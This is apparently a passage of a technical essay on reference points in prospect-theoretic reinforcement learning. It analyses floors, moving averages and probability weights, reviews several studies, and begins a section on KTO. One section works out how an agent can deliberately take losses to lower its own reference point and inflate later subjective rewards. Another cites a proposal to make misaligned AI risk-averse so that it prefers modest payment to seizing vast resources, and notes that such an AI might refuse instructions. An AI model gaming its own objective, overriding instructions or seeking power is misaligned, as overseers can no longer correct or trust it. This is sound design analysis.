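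In *Aspirations as reference points*, Hoffmann (2013) asked 172 people to state a personal goal and then make six risky choices in a row. The goal was their main reference point in the early choices, but their starting wealth became more important in the later ones. A running average would be a poor model of people whose reference point moves back towards their starting wealth.

### Plans the agent does not keep

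An agent that doesn't foresee changes in its reference point may make plans that it later abandons. Suppose the two-round agent begins with r = 100 and plans for a first-round reward of 0. The second round will offer a choice between a sure 50 and an even chance of 0 or 100. With r = 100, the agent values the gamble as highly as a sure 54.5, so it plans to gamble. It would even agree to give up as much as about 3.7 in that event to keep the gamble available.

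If the first round pays 0, the agent expects only 50 in total and lowers r to 50. It then values the gamble at 38.3 and takes the sure 50. Updating the reference point prevents a gamble to escape losses, but the agent may already have paid for an option it will not use.

Beggs discusses a related case in which the reference point is the agent's expectation from the previous period. Such an agent acts to avoid disappointing its old expectations, and its plans are generally inconsistent over time. Risk-sensitive Q-learning avoids this inconsistency if the agent knows each step's reward when it chooses and only the next state is uncertain. The reference point for each state then already reflects any bad news that led there, and the agent plans with the same reference points it will use later.

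A designer can also avoid broken plans by updating r only between episodes. But the agent then keeps its old reference point after a bad start, when the expected-value benchmark encourages it to gamble. The designer has to choose between consistency and a quick recovery unless the reference point is low enough to make recovery unnecessary.

### Keeping a moving reference point low

**Freezing the reference point** stops the drift, but how safe this is depends on where the designer freezes it. A guaranteed floor keeps all the advantages of a floor. If the designer instead freezes it at a learned average, which is an expected-value benchmark, of 10, and rewards then fall permanently to around 5, the agent will keep taking the even chance of 10 or 0.

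DellaVigna and LiCalzi's agent averages all past rewards equally, which has almost the same effect after a long history. If an agent received 10 on each of 1,000 steps and then averaged 5 per step, its reference point r would take about 500 more steps to fall below 8.3.

**A reference point that can only fall** becomes a learned floor. The agent updates r after a loss and leaves it unchanged after a gain. With an even chance of 0 or 100, η = 0.1 and r starting at 50, each 0 lowers r by 10%. After 38 zeros, which take about 76 steps on average, r is below 1, so another 0 is a very small loss.

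The agent still has to experience bad outcomes before it can adjust to them, so a learned reference point gives no protection the first time a disaster is possible. A single disaster can also leave the agent permanently less cautious. For example, if the reference point r is 0 and the agent receives −10,000, r falls to −1,000. The agent will then value an even chance of 0 or 100 at 49.9 instead of 45.5.

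**Capping the reference point** doesn't require any such experience. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata* (2018) describes a learning rule that keeps the aspiration between a lower and an upper limit, and limits how strongly the agent reacts to a reward far below the aspiration. If the designer of a prospect-theoretic agent uses a running average of rewards as the reference point and caps it at the lowest possible reward, the agent will never treat a reward as a loss. But the reference point will then nearly always equal the cap, so the designer might as well use a fixed baseline.

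A more flexible option is to place the reference point a fixed distance g below the learned estimate. In risk-sensitive Q-learning, this means replacing u(δ) with

```
u(δ + g) − u(g)
```

The second term keeps the agent's estimate unchanged after a perfectly predicted reward. Choosing u(g) as the acceptance level in the framework of Shen and colleagues has the same effect. With the standard parameters and g = 100, the agent learns a value of about 48.5 for an even chance of 0 or 100. Its reference point is then about −51.5, so both outcomes are gains.

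Adding a constant to every outcome still has no effect, but the convex region now begins only 100 below what the agent expects. The designer needs to know the largest possible shortfall instead of the worst possible return, which may be easier if rewards drift over time. The agent loses most of the caution that came from loss aversion, and it can still favor a gamble with a rare loss that exceeds the margin.

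**Rising rewards** stay ahead of a running average. If rewards rise by c at every step, the average r eventually trails them by c/η. With η = 0.1, a rise of 5 per step creates a margin of 50, so a drop of up to 50 is not a loss. But after 1,000 steps, rewards would have to be about 5,000 higher than at the start. If the increases stop, the margin shrinks by a tenth at each step and falls below half its original size after seven steps. Larger rewards for later steps also give the agent a reason to prolong the episode.

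### When the agent can move its own reference point

An agent that takes account of the long-term effects of its actions may learn to deliberately keep its reference point low. The simplest case is a reference point that can only fall. Suppose the standard agent receives 10 at every step, r is 0 and η is 0.1. It can instead accept −100 once, which lowers r to −10. This reduces its total subjective value by about 137, including the reward it gave up. Each later reward of 10 then has a subjective value of 14.0 instead of 7.6, so the agent gains overall if at least 22 steps remain.

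A running average that moves both ways makes this harder, because good rewards soon raise it again. But deliberate losses can still pay. Suppose the agent earns d more than its reference point on each of n steps, then falls nd below it once. The rises and the fall in r cancel, so the agent can repeat the cycle. Its total value over one cycle is

```
n · d^α − λ · (n · d)^α
```

This is positive if n is greater than λ^(1/(1−α)), the same threshold as in the odds condition. The agent again combines many small gains with one large loss, but now by choice and without uncertainty. The cycle needs more than 861 good steps with the standard parameters, but only 6 with α = 0.5 and λ = 2.25.

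For example, suppose α = 0.5, the agent can receive any reward up to 10 at each step, and r is 8.1. The agent takes 9.1, then 9.2, and so on up to 10.0, gaining 1 relative to its reference point each time. After these ten steps, r is 9.1. The agent then takes −0.9, which returns r to 8.1. The agent values this cycle at about 2.9, and its average reward is 8.6. Taking 10 at every step would earn more, but those rewards would have zero value to the agent once r had reached 10. Over a long enough task, the agent therefore prefers to keep crashing.

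Risk-sensitive Q-learning does not create this incentive. The agent chooses the action with the highest estimated value, so it gains nothing by lowering its own estimates. Beggs points out that this choice also maximizes the agent's expected gain relative to the value of the current state, because that value is the same for every action. The agents of Waldner and colleagues avoid the problem by learning from unmodified rewards and applying the value function only when they choose an action.

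For an agent trained on the sum of u(x − r), the designer can remove the incentive to lower r by changing r only between episodes and training the agent to maximize the value of each episode separately. Treating r as a constant when calculating gradients, as the language-model training method KTO does with its own reference point, may not be enough in a task with many steps. If r still changes during the episode, an early loss lowers r and so raises the value of later rewards. A training method that credits earlier actions with later results will then reinforce the actions that caused the loss.

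Using another agent's rewards as the reference point stops an agent from directly controlling its own reference point, but only if it cannot affect those rewards. In a competitive game it usually can, so it may gain by harming its opponent even when this earns it no extra reward. The opponent can also push the agent into the loss domain by doing well.

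## Risk-seeking that remains when every outcome is a gain

A floor keeps the agent out of the convex loss region, but the proof that it then refuses every fair gamble also assumes that it weighs outcomes by their true probabilities. An agent that exaggerates small chances may take a long shot even when no outcome is a loss. In some environments, gambling is the best policy even for an agent with no reference point.

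### The weight of a small chance

Tversky and Kahneman fitted this weighting function to their students' choices:

```
w(p) = p^φ / [p^φ + (1 − p)^φ]^(1/φ)
```

The median value of φ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A value of 1 would leave probabilities unchanged. For gains, the function gives a 1% chance a weight of about 0.055, a 10% chance 0.19, a 50% chance 0.42 and a 99% chance 0.91.

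For gains, the agent applies w to the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome. If a gamble has two outcomes, both gains, the better one gets the weight w(p) and the worse one gets 1 − w(p). For losses, the agent applies w to the chance of doing at least as badly.

The students valued a 1% chance of $200 at a median of $10, although its average payoff is only $2. Their choices were risk-seeking 78% of the time when the chance of a gain was 10% or less, and cautious 80% of the time when the chance of a loss was that small. They showed the opposite attitudes towards likely gains and losses.

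### A long shot at different reference points

A gamble with a 1% chance of 100, and nothing otherwise, is worth 1 on average. The table gives this gamble's certainty equivalent for an agent with the standard parameters.

| Reference point | True probabilities | Weighted probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 0.99 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 0.53 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1.14 | 6.2 |

The agent values the gamble at more than its average in every row when it uses weighted probabilities, but only at r = 100 when it uses true ones. Moving r from 100 to 0 lowers the weighted figure from 6.2 to 3.7, while keeping r at 100 and removing the weights lowers it to 1.1. At the standard parameters, weighting therefore matters more than whether the outcomes count as gains or losses.

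The weighted agent prefers this gamble to a sure 1 at every reference point. The gamble's certainty equivalent is lowest, at about 1.6, when r is also about 1.6. An expected-value benchmark no longer keeps the agent from taking long shots (see the row for r = 1).

Setting the reference point r below the floor as a safety margin makes the problem worse. Lowering r from 0 to −1000 raises the weighted agent's certainty equivalent from 3.7 to 5.5, because the value function curves less over the gamble's outcomes and so does less to offset the exaggerated chance of winning. With r = 0, the agent accepts any fair gamble between a prize and nothing if the chance of winning is below about 24%. With a very low r, that limit rises to about 34%.

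The result depends on α. At α = 0.5, which is close to the estimates of Baillon and colleagues, the weighted agent values the long shot at 0.3 with r = 0 and at 10.7 with r = 100. The reference point then matters more than the weights. A floor works again, but only if it is close to the actual outcomes, because the value rises back to 5.4 with r = −1000.

The relation between α and φ also determines what happens as the chance gets smaller. For a very small p, w(p) is close to p^φ. A fair gamble with an average of 1 pays 1/p, so with r = 0 its value to the agent is about

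```
p^φ × (1/p)^α  =  p^(φ − α)
```

If α is greater than φ, this value grows without limit as p shrinks. For example, the standard agent values a one-in-a-million chance of a million at about 69. If α is less than φ, the value shrinks towards zero.

People may not behave like this at such extremes. Tversky and Kahneman found that their formula fits well for probabilities between 5% and 95%, and they warned that people may either greatly exaggerate very small chances or ignore them. Even at 1% the fit is rough. When the prize doubled from $200 to $400, the students' median value rose only from $10 to $12, whereas the formula predicts a rise from about $7 to $15. But an artificial agent programmed with the formula will apply it to any probability, including untested ones.

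### When an artificial agent would have these weights

An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent averages the rewards it receives, so each outcome counts in proportion to how often it occurs. The agent overweights small probabilities only if a designer builds this into its objective or it learns to do so from people.

Prashanth and colleagues built the standard probability weights into their traffic-signal agent because it was meant to serve people who judge delays this way. The agent scored higher than one that used the same value function with true probabilities, but they scored both agents on the weighted objective. The comparison therefore shows that the training worked but doesn't show whether the weights improved traffic.

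They also argued that exaggerating small chances accounts for possible errors in the agent's model of the world. In their example, a sure $11 is better on average than a 0.1% chance of $10,000, but it would be worse if the true chance were 0.2%. The standard weights overcorrect for this, because with r = 0 the agent would value the 0.1% chance at about $81, although even a 0.2% chance is worth only $20 on average. The weights also always raise small chances, while a model can overestimate a small chance as easily as underestimate it.

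Lepel and Barakat assume that the designer takes the weights from surveys or behavioral studies of the intended users. The standard weighting function is infinitely steep at 0 and 1, and their guarantees require one that is not. They suggest cutting off its two ends and stretching the middle to fit, which also makes the agent favor long shots less. If the designer cuts 1% from each end, the weight of a 1% chance falls from 0.055 to about 0.030, and no small chance gets a weight of more than about 3.6 times its probability. With r = 0, the agent then refuses fair long shots when the chance of winning is below about 1 in 40,000.

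Learning from human text doesn't reliably make language models weight probabilities as people do. The models tested in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) treated unlikely events as even less likely than they were, which would make long shots less attractive, though some were strongly risk-seeking in other respects. A developer would need to measure a particular model's probability weights, for example by fitting them to its choices between gambles, as *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) does for language models and 360 people.

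### Convexity that comes from the environment

The risk-neutral agents that Chen studied have neither weights nor a reference point, but they gamble near failure in declining environments and play safe near it in growing ones. Chen's explanation uses the state value V(S), the total discounted reward the agent can expect from position S onwards. Unlike the value function of prospect theory, it is not a preference that the designer chooses. It follows from the rewards and rules of the environment:

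```
safe:    a + γ·V(S + a)
risky:   p·[g + γ·V(S + g)] + (1 − p)·[−l + γ·V(S − l)]
V(S) = the larger of the two
```

Here a is the change from the safe action, g and l are the gain and loss from the gamble, and γ is the discount factor. At position 0 or below, the agent has failed and V is a fixed penalty.

In the growing environment described earlier, the discount factor is 0.95 and the penalty for failure is 100. The state value is S-shaped, convex in the 30 positions nearest failure and concave beyond them. The agent plays safe in all 30 of those positions, although prospect theory would predict gambling there if the state value were its value function.

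The convexity comes from discounting. The agent climbs one position at a time towards the edge of the danger zone, beyond which losing a single gamble no longer means failure. With d steps left to the edge, its state value is

```
V = 20 + 0.95^d × (V_edge − 20)
```

where 20 is the discounted value of earning 1 per step forever. V_edge is greater than 20 because the gamble pays more on average than the safe action. Each step towards the edge therefore adds more than the last. The factor 0.95^d is 0.36 with 20 steps left, 0.60 with 10 left and 1 at the edge.

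This convexity would make the agent accept some small bets. For example, 15 steps from the edge, it would accept an instant even bet to move 10 positions up or down, if offered one, because the factor would average 0.53 after the bet instead of 0.46. But the only gamble available has a 35% chance of a 30-position fall, which means failure from anywhere in the zone. Failure drops the state value from more than 20 to −100, and the convexity is far too slight to compensate for that.

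In the declining environment, the state value forms a staircase that is concave overall, with each step 5% smaller than the one before. It has no convex region, but the agent still gambles to delay failure in the 16 positions closest to failure. In both environments, the agent's choice depends on where the available actions lead, and the curvature of the state value is a poor predictor of that choice.

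Such an agent can also appear loss-averse. Chen compared how much the state value falls after a lost gamble with how much it rises after a win. In the growing environment, the ratio settles at about 2.23 when the agent is far from failure, almost the same as Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25. This match depends on the settings. When gains and losses are the same size, the ratio is 1.55 if the chance of winning is 55% and 4.34 if it is 80%. The pattern itself is more robust, appearing across 495 settings and in agents that learned by trial and error without knowing the rules.

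A designer who sees an agent gamble when it is behind should therefore check for a failure state before adjusting r. If the gambling stops when the agent can continue after a failure, the environment was probably the cause.

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) describes a risk-neutral AI assistant whose conversation ends if the user's satisfaction falls to zero. A satisfied user adds 10 to the total, a neutral one adds 1, a dissatisfied one subtracts 20 and a very dissatisfied one subtracts 100. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extremely detailed one.

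| Action | Possible results | True average | Average with satisfaction at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

With satisfaction at 10 and one round left, the assistant can lose no more than 10, so it picks the extreme answer. This is another case of truncated payoffs, with the end of the conversation as the cutoff. In a longer conversation, the assistant also has a reason to be cautious, because it earns nothing after the user leaves. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that the balance between these two effects, neither of which involves a reference point, depends on the agent's remaining budget and time.

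### Why not use a concave value function?

A designer who can choose r can usually choose the rest of the value function too. If the agent only needs to be cautious, it is pointless to keep a convex loss region and then work to avoid it. Lepel and Barakat's exponential agent took the sure option in both bandits without anyone having to find a floor for it.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal from an AI research organization, recommends a curve of the same family, known as constant absolute risk aversion. Subtracting a reference point from the outcome has no effect on the agent's choices:

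```
u(x)      =  1 − e^(−kx)
u(x − r)  =  1 − e^(kr) · e^(−kx)
```

The factor e^(kr) is the same for every option, so it cannot change their ranking. For the same reason, the agent's choices do not depend on how much it already has or on unrelated risks it faces.

With Forethought's example value of k = 0.01 per dollar, the agent values an even chance of $100 or nothing at $38 and a 1% chance of $100 at $0.63. A 1% chance of any prize, however large, is worth no more than about $1.01 to it. Forethought wants this property because a misaligned AI would then prefer a modest but likely payment to a less likely chance of seizing vast resources.

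The drawback is extreme caution about large losses. The same agent would pay about $540 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $1,000. Forethought also warns that such an agent might refuse instructions that slightly raise the risk of a catastrophe. A smaller k reduces these problems, but at k = 0.000001 the agent is almost risk-neutral about gambles of around $1,000. The designer no longer has to choose r but must decide how large a loss should make the agent cautious.

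Changing the curve does not remove the other sources of risk-seeking. If an agent uses the exponential curve with k = 0.01 but keeps the standard probability weights, it values a 1% chance of $100 at about $3.60, nearly the same as the prospect-theoretic agent with r = 0, so the designer has to remove the weights too. In the earlier example of an agent 10 positions from failure in a declining environment, an agent with the same exponential curve would still gamble. It would stop only if k were above about 0.015, and it would then give up a good chance of delaying failure.

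### When the designer cannot choose the curve

An agent meant to reproduce people's preferences can't do so if the designer replaces the curve. Lepel and Barakat treat the value function and weights as facts about the users, which the designer has to measure. The reference point is a separate input that the designer can set to any number, but people's preferences depend on it too. If a user was counting on $1,000 and would rather gamble than accept $500, an agent with r = 0 will take the $500, which is more cautious but not what the user wanted.

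The designer has some choice of reference point because people's reference points depend partly on how someone describes the options. Tversky and Kahneman treat this framing as a separate stage before valuation and note that no formal theory of it exists. If users would find more than one description of the same decision natural, the designer can choose the one with the lowest reference point. If the agent only has to predict people's choices, the designer doesn't have this freedom, because r has to match their reference points.

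The designer has less control when an agent acquires its attitude to risk in training. A language model has no line of code that contains r, and researchers can only infer a value function from its choices. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), versions of prospect theory best described the choices of eight out of nine models. But the estimates of λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, and most models usually took the sure option when it equaled the gamble's average. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) found that the theory fits larger models better and does not describe some models at all. Even if a prompt could shift a model's reference point, the effect might be small if the model has little loss aversion.

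Further training can change the curve itself. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote first-person descriptions of an agent with Forethought's example curve, then trained four language models to answer as if those descriptions were always in their instructions. The two Gemma models learned to choose almost as cautiously as copies that had a description in their instructions, while the two Qwen models improved much less.

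The training had side effects. All four models became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards, and the larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question designed to test whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. The target itself is also demanding. In one test question, the model has $70,000 and must choose between two gambles:

- an 86% chance of winning $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing everything
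- a 78% chance of winning $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing everything

The first answer is correct for the target curve, although it is worth about $665,000 less on average. This kind of training makes a model more cautious but gives the designer no reference point to set. The designer can check the result only by testing the model's choices.

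## Reference points used in prospect-theoretic reinforcement learning

Most researchers who have built prospect-theoretic agents wanted the agents to serve or imitate people, so they looked for a reference point that people could plausibly have. That is a different aim from keeping the agent out of the loss domain.

### Traffic lights judged against a timer

The traffic-signal agent of Prashanth and colleagues used as its reference point the delay under a separate, pre-timed controller, which changes the lights on a fixed schedule. For a driver, a shorter delay is a gain and a longer one is a loss. Each path through the simulated road network has its own reference delay. The paper does not specify whether this is a single number for the path, such as an average, or a new figure from each run of the pre-timed controller.

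The agent's score for a path is the prospect-theoretic value of the delays on it, with the standard curve and probability weights. The overall score is the average of the path scores, weighted by how many drivers use each path. To train the agent, Prashanth and colleagues nudged all its settings in a random direction and then in the opposite one, ran a 500-step simulation with each version, and moved the settings toward the better score. They repeated this 200 times, then tested the trained agent in 100 simulations of 1,000 steps each.

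Besides the version with true probabilities, Prashanth and colleagues trained a controller on plain average delay. It scored lowest of the three, but the test used the fully prospect-theoretic controller's own objective, which again gave that controller an advantage. They published only these scores, not the delays, so we can't tell which controller kept drivers waiting least.

They gave no particular reason for using the timer as the reference, except that the theory needs one. It is a reasonable guess at what drivers are used to, but it has side effects. Suppose a driver on a busy path waits 100 seconds instead of the 120 they would wait under the timer, and a driver on a quiet path waits 30 seconds instead of 20. The first driver has a gain and the second a loss. If the agent uses true probabilities and the two paths have equal traffic, it would cut one second from the second driver's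 wait even if this added two seconds to the first driver's.

### How the timer lost to itself

Prashanth and colleagues scored the pre-timed controller the same way, and it got −46.14. This looks odd, because the reference delays came from that controller, so it should break even.

Loss aversion explains it. Suppose the reference delay for a path is the timer's average, and that half the drivers wait d less than this and half wait d more. The standard weights turn a probability of one half into 0.42 for gains and 0.45 for losses, so the score is

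```
0.42 × d^0.88  −  2.25 × 0.45 × d^0.88   ≈   −0.60 × d^0.88
```

With d = 20, the score is −8.4, even though the average delay equals the reference. A score of −46.14 corresponds to d ≈ 139. Real delays are less regular, but any similar spread around the reference gives a negative score.

The same thing happens if the reference delays come from a separate run of the timer, because the two runs will differ by chance. The score would be zero only if Prashanth and colleagues had compared each delay with itself, so the negative figure rules that out. Some of the shortfall could also arise because the runs differed in other ways, for example if the reference runs were shorter and queues had less time to build up.

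The break-even point for this experiment is therefore −46.14, not zero. A controller that scores −20 has done better than the timer but may not have shortened the average wait, because reducing d from 139 to 50 while keeping the same average raises the score to about −19.

Drivers may welcome more predictable delays, so this could be an improvement. Beyond the reference delay, however, the agent prefers unequal delays. Making every driver on a path wait 30 longer than the reference has a value of −44.9, while making half of them wait 60 longer and the rest no longer than the reference has a value of −37.5. In this task, the convex loss region affects how the agent distributes delays among drivers as well as the risks it takes with each one.

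### Lower reference points and higher scores

Lepel and Barakat varied the reference point in an experiment on Bitcoin trading. At each step, their agent could bet on the price rising, bet on it falling or stay out of the market. The reward was the logarithm of the ratio of the portfolio's value to its value one step earlier, after fees and interest, so the return over an episode measured total growth. The price data covered May 2018 to March 2022. Each agent trained for 100 episodes of 25 steps, and the results are medians over ten runs.

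The agent scored higher when the reference point r was lower. Lepel and Barakat explain that only returns above the reference point count as positive. But then the scores would rise even if the agent made exactly the same trades. With the standard parameters, a certain return of 0.1 has a value of −2.05 when r = 1, 0.13 when r = 0 and 1.09 when r = −1. Lowering r raises the score of every policy, so it must also raise the best score.

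The loss bandit shows how to distinguish this relabelling from a real change in behavior. The table gives both policies' scores at two reference points, using the parameters from that experiment and no probability weighting.

| Policy | Score at r = 0 | Score at r = −5 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the gamble | −3.28 | 1.31 | −2.5 |
| Always take the sure loss | −3.79 | 1.93 | −2 |

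An agent trained at r = −5 takes the sure loss and scores 5.21 higher than one trained at r = 0, which gambles. The gambling policy would score 1.31 at r = −5, so 4.59 of the difference comes from moving the reference point and only 0.62 from the better policy. Lowering r again, to −6, raises the score to 2.30 without changing the agent's behavior.

For the trading experiment, Lepel and Barakat report only each agent's score at its own reference point, which is not enough to tell whether the reference point changed the trading. That would require comparing the agents' positions, plain returns, or scores at a common reference point. Waldner and colleagues' comparison is more useful because they report how often the agents in their games cooperated under each rule for setting r.

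Changing the reference point may change which trades the agent makes. Suppose a return is equally likely to be 0.2 or −0.2. With the standard parameters and true probabilities, an agent with r = 0 would give up about 0.047 to avoid the risk, while one with r = −1 would give up only about 0.002. Over this range, lowering the reference point should make the agent trade more boldly, because it removes the effect of loss aversion. The higher scores could therefore come with greater risks.

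A guaranteed floor would also be hard to find in this task. The logarithm of a portfolio's value falls without limit as the value approaches zero, so the return has no lower bound unless the environment stops trading first.

The curvature parameter, α, causes the same problem with scores. Lepel and Barakat found that lower values of α gave higher scores in the trading task, where returns were below 1. Raising a positive number below 1 to a smaller power gives a larger result, so a return of 0.1 has a value of 0.13 at α = 0.88 and 0.32 at α = 0.5. The effect reverses for returns above 1. In a pendulum-balancing task, they reported a much higher score at α = 1.4. A return of 200 has a value of 1,665 at that setting and 106 at α = 0.88. The higher scores therefore do not show that the agent traded or balanced better.

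### Reference points measured from people

Lepel and Barakat remark that in applications involving people, designers typically learn the reference point from data and tune it to the individual. Their example is a hypothetical agent that helps a doctor treat chronic pain. Each patient judges pain against a personal baseline, so a drop from 7 to 5 can mean different things to different patients.

A treatment that lowers pain from 7 to 5 removes the whole loss for a patient whose reference point is 5, and this relief is worth 4.1 with the standard parameters. A patient whose reference point is 3 is still in the loss domain afterwards, and the same relief is worth 3.5. A designer who wanted a floor might set the reference point at 10, the worst pain on the scale. No pain level would then be a loss, but the relief would be worth only 1.5, and the agent would no longer represent either patient.

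Lepel and Barakat want this agent to take risks when a patient's pain greatly exceeds the patient's reference point. They expect it to prescribe opioids in that case and to move to other treatments as the risk of dependency grows. An agent that simply avoids risk would probably withhold opioids unless the pain became extreme. They did not train such an agent, so this is only an argument about what prospect theory could offer. It is still a reason someone might want an agent to enter the convex loss region.

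Lepel and Barakat made agents more cautious in their experiments by changing parts of the objective other than the reference point. In one experiment, an agent decided how much electricity to buy or sell over 24 hours for a simulated home with solar panels and a battery. They trained cautious, neutral and risk-seeking versions by changing the probability weights. One of the cautious weighting functions treats a 50% chance of a gain as 25%, while a risk-seeking one treats it as 72%.

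The cautious version kept more electricity in the battery until the end of the day, and its worst results were better than those of the other two versions. The risk-seeking version sold heavily when prices were high, at the risk of having to buy electricity back later, and its top results were the highest of the three. The neutral version had the highest average. Unlike the trading scores, these comparisons show an actual change in behavior, because they use the distribution of plain returns.

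### Zero cost as the reference point

Ramasubramanian and colleagues did not explicitly choose a reference point, but their formula changes at a cost of zero, which makes zero the reference point. Their agent crosses a grid while trying to keep its costs low. An ordinary square costs 1, and squares with obstacles cost 5 in the smaller grid and between 10 and 40 in the larger one. Every outcome is therefore a loss. This is the reverse of using a floor as the reference point, where no outcome counts as a loss.

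The value function alone would make such an agent gamble. With an exponent of 0.88, a sure cost of 5 is weighted as 4.1 and an even chance of a cost of 1 or 9 as 4.0, so the agent prefers the gamble. Loss aversion does not contribute to this preference, because Ramasubramanian and colleagues left out the loss-aversion multiplier λ.

In the experiments, however, the agents were cautious. On the larger grid, the better of the two prospect-theoretic algorithms hit the obstacle with the smallest penalty 0.01 times per journey on average, compared with 29.82 times for ordinary Q-learning. The probability weights can explain this caution. Away from the edges of the grid, the agent has about a 3.3% chance of slipping into any particular wrong square, and the weighting function raises this to about 11%. If an adjacent square has an obstacle with a penalty of 5, the average penalty for the next move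 is about 1.13, but the agent treats it like a certain penalty of 1.39.

This agent avoids rare large costs even though its reference point, r = 0, is the worst one for avoiding risk. A designer who saw only this behavior might wrongly conclude that r = 0 is safe. If the same agent faced an even chance of a small or a large cost, its probability weights would make it more willing to gamble, because they understate a probability of one half.

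The comparison with Q-learning is also weaker than it appears from the numbers. The Q-learning agent entered a square with a cost of 10 about 30 times in one journey, which an agent that minimizes average cost has no reason to do, so it had probably not learned the task well. Unlike ordinary Q-learning, the new algorithms also try each action several times and continue from the best result. Ramasubramanian and colleagues concluded that their agents behaved like human users, but they compared the agents only with one another, not with people.

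### A fixed point on the scale of future rewards

Borkar and Chandak (2021), in *Prospect-theoretic Q-learning*, studied an agent that distorts its estimate of future reward. The current reward enters the calculation unchanged. The agent then adds a discounted future value that has passed through an S-shaped curve, which exaggerates both how good a future above the reference point is and how bad a future below it is. In *Prospect Theoretic Q-Learning* (2020), a talk on the method, Chandak used the curve

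```
u(x) = L / (1 + e^(−β(x − r)))
```

where L is the curve's upper limit and β sets its steepness. The reference point is a fixed number, unlike in the TD-error methods, where it follows the agent's own estimate. The curve is symmetric around r, so it has no loss aversion. It is still convex below r, and an agent with low estimates will gamble. With L = 10, β = 1 and r = 5, a sure future of 3 counts as 1.2, while an even chance of 1 or 5 counts as 2.6.

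Another problem with a steep curve is that what the agent learns can depend on its initial estimates. Chandak tested randomly generated tasks with between 2 and 100 states. When the curve was gentle or future rewards counted for little, learning always reached the same result. When the curve was very steep, learning usually settled on either a high set of estimates or a low one.

A task with one state and one action is enough to show this. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step and the discount factor is 0.9, so the true value is 10. With the curve above, the final estimate q must satisfy

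```
q  =  1 + 0.9 × u(q)
```

This equation has stable solutions at about 1.2 and 9.9. Given the same rewards, an agent whose first estimate is below about 4.6 ends up at 1.2, and one that starts higher ends up at 9.9. The agent with the low estimate treats its future as a loss, and the curve shrinks the value of that future further, so the estimate stays low.

Chandak also hand-built a task with four states, in which every reward was 2 and the two actions were identical. The agent's choices could make no difference, yet there were four stable sets of estimates. Apart from this example, learning settled only on the highest or lowest set.

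Chandak's rewards are all positive, so r = 0 would lie below all of them. In the one-state task, this removes the low solution, and the agent learns a value of almost exactly 10 from any initial estimate. But the curve is then nearly flat over good futures, so the agent can hardly tell them apart. Futures of 8 and 10 differ by only 0.003 after the distortion. Lowering β makes the curve gentler, which also removes the low solution without changing r. With r = 5, any β below about 0.44 gives a single solution.

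The method was designed to model how people actually behave. The two solutions might be useful for describing a person trapped by low expectations, but for most artificial agents the low solution would be a failure of learning.

### Games with several agents

More recent work has put prospect-theoretic agents into games where each agent's risks depend on what the others do. Waldner and colleagues used prospect theory to represent human players alongside AI ones, and called it the most respected account of how people depart from rational choice.

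Ghaemi, Kebriaei and colleagues (2024) use prospect theory for a similar reason. Ordinary multi-agent learning assumes that agents are indifferent to risk and see probabilities accurately, which is a poor assumption when the agents must account for human economic or social preferences.

*Modeling Human Behavior Without Humans* (2025) adds prospect theory to an existing method for training several agents together. The designer can tune the agents' attitudes to risk, from exploratory and risk-seeking to conservative and loss-averse. The purpose is still to produce human-like behavior, but without collecting data from people.

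### Whether anyone chose the reference point to prevent gambling

The table compares the reference points and the reasons for them. It includes the investment study by Shen and colleagues, in which the agent learns its reference point.

| System | Reference point | Where the value function applies | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prashanth and colleagues: traffic lights | Delays under a pre-timed controller | Drivers' delays on each path | Reflect drivers' attitudes to delay |
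| Ramasubramanian and colleagues: crossing a grid | Zero cost | Current cost plus discounted future cost | Behave like a human user |
| Borkar and Chandak: general Q-learning | Fixed midpoint of the curve | Estimated future reward | Model actual human behavior |
| Shen and colleagues: investing | The agent's current estimate | TD error | Explain people's choices |
| Lepel and Barakat: trading | Several fixed values | Whole return | Show how the reference point affects the result |
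| Waldner and colleagues: games | Own average, opponent's average or expected earnings | Learned payoffs, when choosing an action | Represent human players |

None of these researchers set the reference point to keep the agent out of losses. Several treat risk-seeking among losses as behavior the agent should reproduce. Prashanth and colleagues introduce prospect theory with a person who prefers an even chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $500. Lepel and Barakat present their agent's gamble in the loss bandit as a success, because an ordinary cautious agent could not show both the human caution about gains and the human risk-seeking about losses with the same settings.

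There may be exceptions elsewhere, such as in the multi-agent study by Danis, Parmacek and colleagues (2023) or the trading system by Foo, Lesmana and Pun (2023), both of which Lepel and Barakat cite. Designers of trading systems have an interest in limiting losses. Lepel and Barakat warn that a designer using their own approach could specify the value function or weights wrongly, that learning these from data could reinforce undesirable biases, and that someone could use a model of people's behavior to manipulate them. They recommend careful calibration and testing before anyone uses such a system with people, but they do not suggest lowering the reference point as a safeguard.

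The case for a floor therefore rests on proofs and calculations, without a training experiment designed to test it. A researcher could easily run one by training agents on the loss bandit at several reference points, with the rewards and all other settings held fixed, and recording how often each agent gambles. A longer task would show whether an agent with a floor also stays cautious after a bad start.

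The longer task would need a risk-neutral agent for comparison, because Chen's agents gambled near failure even though they had no reference point. If the risk-neutral agent gambles as often as the prospect-theoretic one, lowering the reference point is unlikely to reduce the gambling.

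## Reference points in language-model training

Developers of language models use reference points too, and some borrow them directly from prospect theory. In some training methods, the reference point affects only how much the model learns from each example. In others, it is part of the reward the model maximizes, so it can make the model cautious or risk-seeking.

### How KTO works

A language model first learns to predict text, then learns from examples of good answers, and finally learns from judgments of answers. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method for the final stage that needs only a label for each answer, desirable or undesirable.

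During training, KTO compares the model with a frozen copy of its starting version. The implied reward R of an answer measures how much more likely the model has become to give it:

```
R = log( probability of the answer now / probability at the start )
```

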